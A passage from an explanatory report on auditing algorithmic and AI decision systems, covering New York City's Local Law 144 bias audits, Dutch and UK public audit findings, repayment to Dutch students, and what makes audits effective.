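| The firm corrects proven errors at no charge | The city leaves a wrong score in place to save money |
| These rights continue after the contract ends | The evidence disappears when the city changes supplier |

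A small city may not be able to get such terms from a large language model company that sells the same service to everyone. It could buy jointly with other cities or choose an open model that it can run and archive itself. Both options take time and money, but less if the city plans for them before staff depend on the system.

### Checking a secret system in confidence

A court can examine secret evidence in private. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive lets judges restrict documents and hearings to a small group and publish a judgment without the secret passages. The group must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. These rules are for lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets, but the Vienna court considered whether similar ones could work in CK's case.

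The procedure in the European ruling protects CK less, because the court may read the material and decide that she can't see it. She then couldn't answer the evidence against her, much like the Dutch woman who lost her sickness allowance over medical reports she had not seen. Letting CK's own expert read the material under a duty of confidentiality would be fairer. A court-appointed expert could check the formula but might not know which facts about CK's life were wrong.

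A closed hearing about one person can't reveal a pattern across decisions. Auditors can look for one better during a supervised visit to a secure room, which also protects a company against copying better than a written promise does. For some questions, a zero-knowledge proof could reduce the exposure further. But auditors need enough material to repeat the calculation. In Houston, an expert who had seen some of the code still could not reproduce any teacher's score without the full equations, decision rules and assumptions.

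Contract terms should come first because the other two remedies depend on someone having kept the evidence. If a supplier refuses every form of confidential inspection, a public body should apply the Houston judge's reasoning without waiting for a lawsuit. The company may keep its secret, but the public body should not use the system to take away people's jobs or income.

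## Have audits of AI decisions changed anything?

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. No other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial systems before, so the law is a good test of compulsory audits. The audits seem to have achieved little so far, partly because employers can decide for themselves that the law doesn't cover them, though some audits that no law required have achieved more.

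### What a New York bias audit measures

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Under its guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an auditor must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the software selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In both cases,

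impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

The median can be a misleading cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate. An audit that uses the median doesn't show this gap.

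The audit also leaves out age and disability, and it doesn't test whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a large disparity has to publish a summary, but the law doesn't require it to change anything. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

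The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer needs an audit only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the department's rules, this means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each, needs an audit. An employer that uses the same software but gives the score 30 per cent and the other two 35 per cent each doesn't need one, although the score could still decide who gets the job.

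Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion", and outsiders rarely learn how employers decided. If only 20 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, the 18 published audits would mean 90 per cent compliance, but if 200 did, they would mean 9 per cent. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it.

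There are other innocent explanations. Some employers may have no such software, and some may have emailed their notices to applicants, which the students would have missed because they didn't apply for jobs. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had avoided using them for New York jobs because of the law. That is a change in behaviour, but whether it helped applicants depends on how fair the human decisions are, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit those.

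Some employers probably withhold bad results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish the results. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories before the students began searching, though it may have stopped using the tool. Withholding can make financial sense because a published disparity could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more than the maximum fine, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year.

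### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and software vendors. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the results of *Null Compliance*, which had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. Those 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of reports.

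Missing data make many of the ratios unreliable. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each result by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group had *a* applicants of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, its true selection rate lies between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x).

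In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose 20 more applicants hadn't stated their sex. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, it selected 40 of 120 women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.67. If all 20 were women it selected, the ratio rises to 1. On the first assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme, 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead distributed the unknown applicants like the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

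Some audits barely tested the software. An auditor without enough real data may use "test data". The department has set no requirements for this data, and some auditors used a random number generator to produce the scores. A fair generator will treat every group alike, so the result doesn't show whether the software does. A less obvious problem is that the rules let an auditor combine data from several employers, and a reader usually can't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report.

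Tools are also hard to follow over time. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart from 2024. Some employers posted the new report at the same web address as the previous one, erasing it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit, with the tool's version number, to a public archive and keep old audits available.

### How the city enforced the law

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

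In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. The department that enforces the law may have received few complaints partly because the city's hotline didn't pass them on. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

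The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 came from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits. So a company that published nothing was less likely to attract the department's attention than one that had at least tried to comply.

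Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account matches the law firm's. They report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to investigate all potential violations, to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The last refusal is the most damaging because applicants who get no notice rarely know they have anything to complain about.

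Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October 2026 Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff can't fix a definition that exempts an employer for changing a few percentages, but the department could tighten the weighting test without a new law because the test comes from its own rules.

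Nobody can yet say whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. That would take data on hiring before and after the law, including from employers that published nothing.

### Public audit offices

A national audit office doesn't depend on business from the organisations it audits, and it can choose what to examine. The Netherlands Court of Audit began with a general study, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), which concluded that the government designed its algorithms around its own interests more than those of citizens. The government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court drew one up in consultation with government organisations.

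The Netherlands Court of Audit then applied these requirements to nine algorithms, and six failed, according to its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The police, for instance, had not checked their crime-prediction system for bias. The nine ranged from a program that finds the right address for a traffic fine to one that partly automates decisions on housing benefit. The Court used a risk analysis to choose them, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

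In October 2024 the Court published a survey of AI across the government. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the survey found 433 systems that the government was using or had tested. The organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5 per cent were in the public register of algorithms. In July, the Dutch data protection authority had warned that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). The survey did not retest the nine systems from the earlier audit, so it does not show whether the six organisations fixed theirs, but two years after that audit many other organisations had not done the basic checks.

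The UK's National Audit Office had a more traceable effect. In July 2023 it examined the welfare department's use of machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. It reported that the department had limited ability to test for unfair effects, partly because many claimants didn't answer optional questions about their background. In February 2024 the department's fairness analysis found statistically significant disparities between groups. The public learned the details only that December, after campaigners made a freedom of information request. The sequence suggests that outside pressure can get an organisation to measure bias, but the department kept the system, arguing that a member of staff always makes the final decision.

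### Repayment to Dutch students

The Dutch student finance agency stopped using a risk profile after journalists reported in June 2023 that nearly all the accused students in a set of cases handled by lawyers had a migration background. The profile had selected students for home visits to check whether they lived away from their parents, which entitled them to a larger grant. The consulting firm PwC then investigated for the government. In March 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, and figures that Holstege and colleagues obtained from the statistics office later supported that conclusion.

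In November 2024 the government announced it would set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students. It reversed the penalties because the selection had been unlawful, so students didn't each have to prove where they had lived. This is rare, because people affected by a pattern found in an audit usually have to bring their own cases.

Several conditions helped. The rules were simple enough to examine, the national statistics office could supply data on origin, and the childcare benefits scandal had made ministers wary of defending another discriminatory system. The minister could also stop the checks and repay the money, just as Amsterdam's leaders could end Smart Check when its pilot went badly. Even so, the profile had been in use for about 11 years, and journalists raised concerns about it before the auditors did.

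### Audits as false reassurance

An audit that changes nothing can still do harm if it makes a bad system look respectable. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in the 1990s that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable" (quoted by Verma and colleagues). An organisation that expects auditors produces things they can check, such as policies, forms and signatures, and these can stop matching the work they are supposed to describe. For example, every file can have its compulsory field for reasons filled in even if investigators approve every flag within a minute.

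New York's audits provide evidence for this concern. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The published version of that audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, displayed every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

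Auditors also have a motive to please the companies that hire them. Under Local Law 144, an auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, help develop the tool or have a financial interest in either company. But one of those companies normally chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor with a reputation for harsh reports may lose customers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can therefore look for a lenient method as well as a lenient auditor. The EU's conformity assessments carry a similar risk, because most providers will assess themselves.

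The critique shows that a published audit should not count as proof of fairness, and that some audits will be worthless if the law requires them without specifying what a good one contains. It doesn't show that audits are worse than no audits. Researchers could expose the random test data and missing applicants only because the law had forced some employers to publish.

### What makes audits effective

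The best evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from pollution control. In a 2013 paper, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant hired its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit.

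The plants in that group also reduced their pollution. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the regulator's heaviest penalties, so honest reports probably worked because they could lead to sanctions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. An emissions limit is also a clearer standard than fairness. Still, a city could copy the design fairly easily by charging employers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and repeating a sample of their calculations.

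Publishing an audit can lead companies to improve their products even without sanctions. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It named three companies, whose products did worst on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later. Microsoft's error rate for these women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent, and IBM's from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent. Microsoft and IBM may have tuned their products to the test, but the contrast suggests that naming them helped. Publicity probably works better on large companies with reputations to protect than on vendors that sell fraud scores to small cities.

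Financial auditing is the usual model for AI audits, and its rules have developed over more than a century. Verma and colleagues write that financial auditing has established tools and measures, while AI auditing has no agreed ones. The table compares the audit of a company listed on a US stock exchange with a New York bias audit.

| Question | Financial audit | Local Law 144 bias audit |
|---|---|---|
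| Who pays the auditor? | The company | Usually the employer or the vendor |
| Who may do the audit? | Firms registered with a national regulator | Anyone who meets the independence rule; the city approves no auditors |
| What is the verdict? | Whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances | None required, only rates and ratios |
| Where does the result appear? | In a central public database | On the employer's website or one it links to |
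| Who checks the auditor? | The regulator inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them | Nobody routinely |
| What must follow a bad result? | The company must correct material errors in its accounts | Nothing under this law |

As the first row shows, financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and restricted the consulting work they could sell to companies they audit. The board still found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. It picks many audits because they look risky, so the overall rate is probably lower. But if trained auditors with detailed standards and a powerful regulator fail this often, an unregulated AI auditor deserves much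 less trust.

A duty to respond helps only if the organisation also has to act. The department in New York answered the Comptroller point by point and still declined to look for hidden violations. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that the city had only partially carried out recommendations that state auditors made in 2023 about its own AI. A stronger rule would give a deployer a fixed period to correct each serious finding or publicly justify its refusal, and let a regulator suspend the system if the deployer did neither.

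Suspending an algorithm also has drawbacks. The Netherlands Court of Audit observed that when the Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm for assessing applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A regulator should therefore check the manual process that replaces an algorithm, particularly if the caseworkers are biased too, as in Amsterdam.
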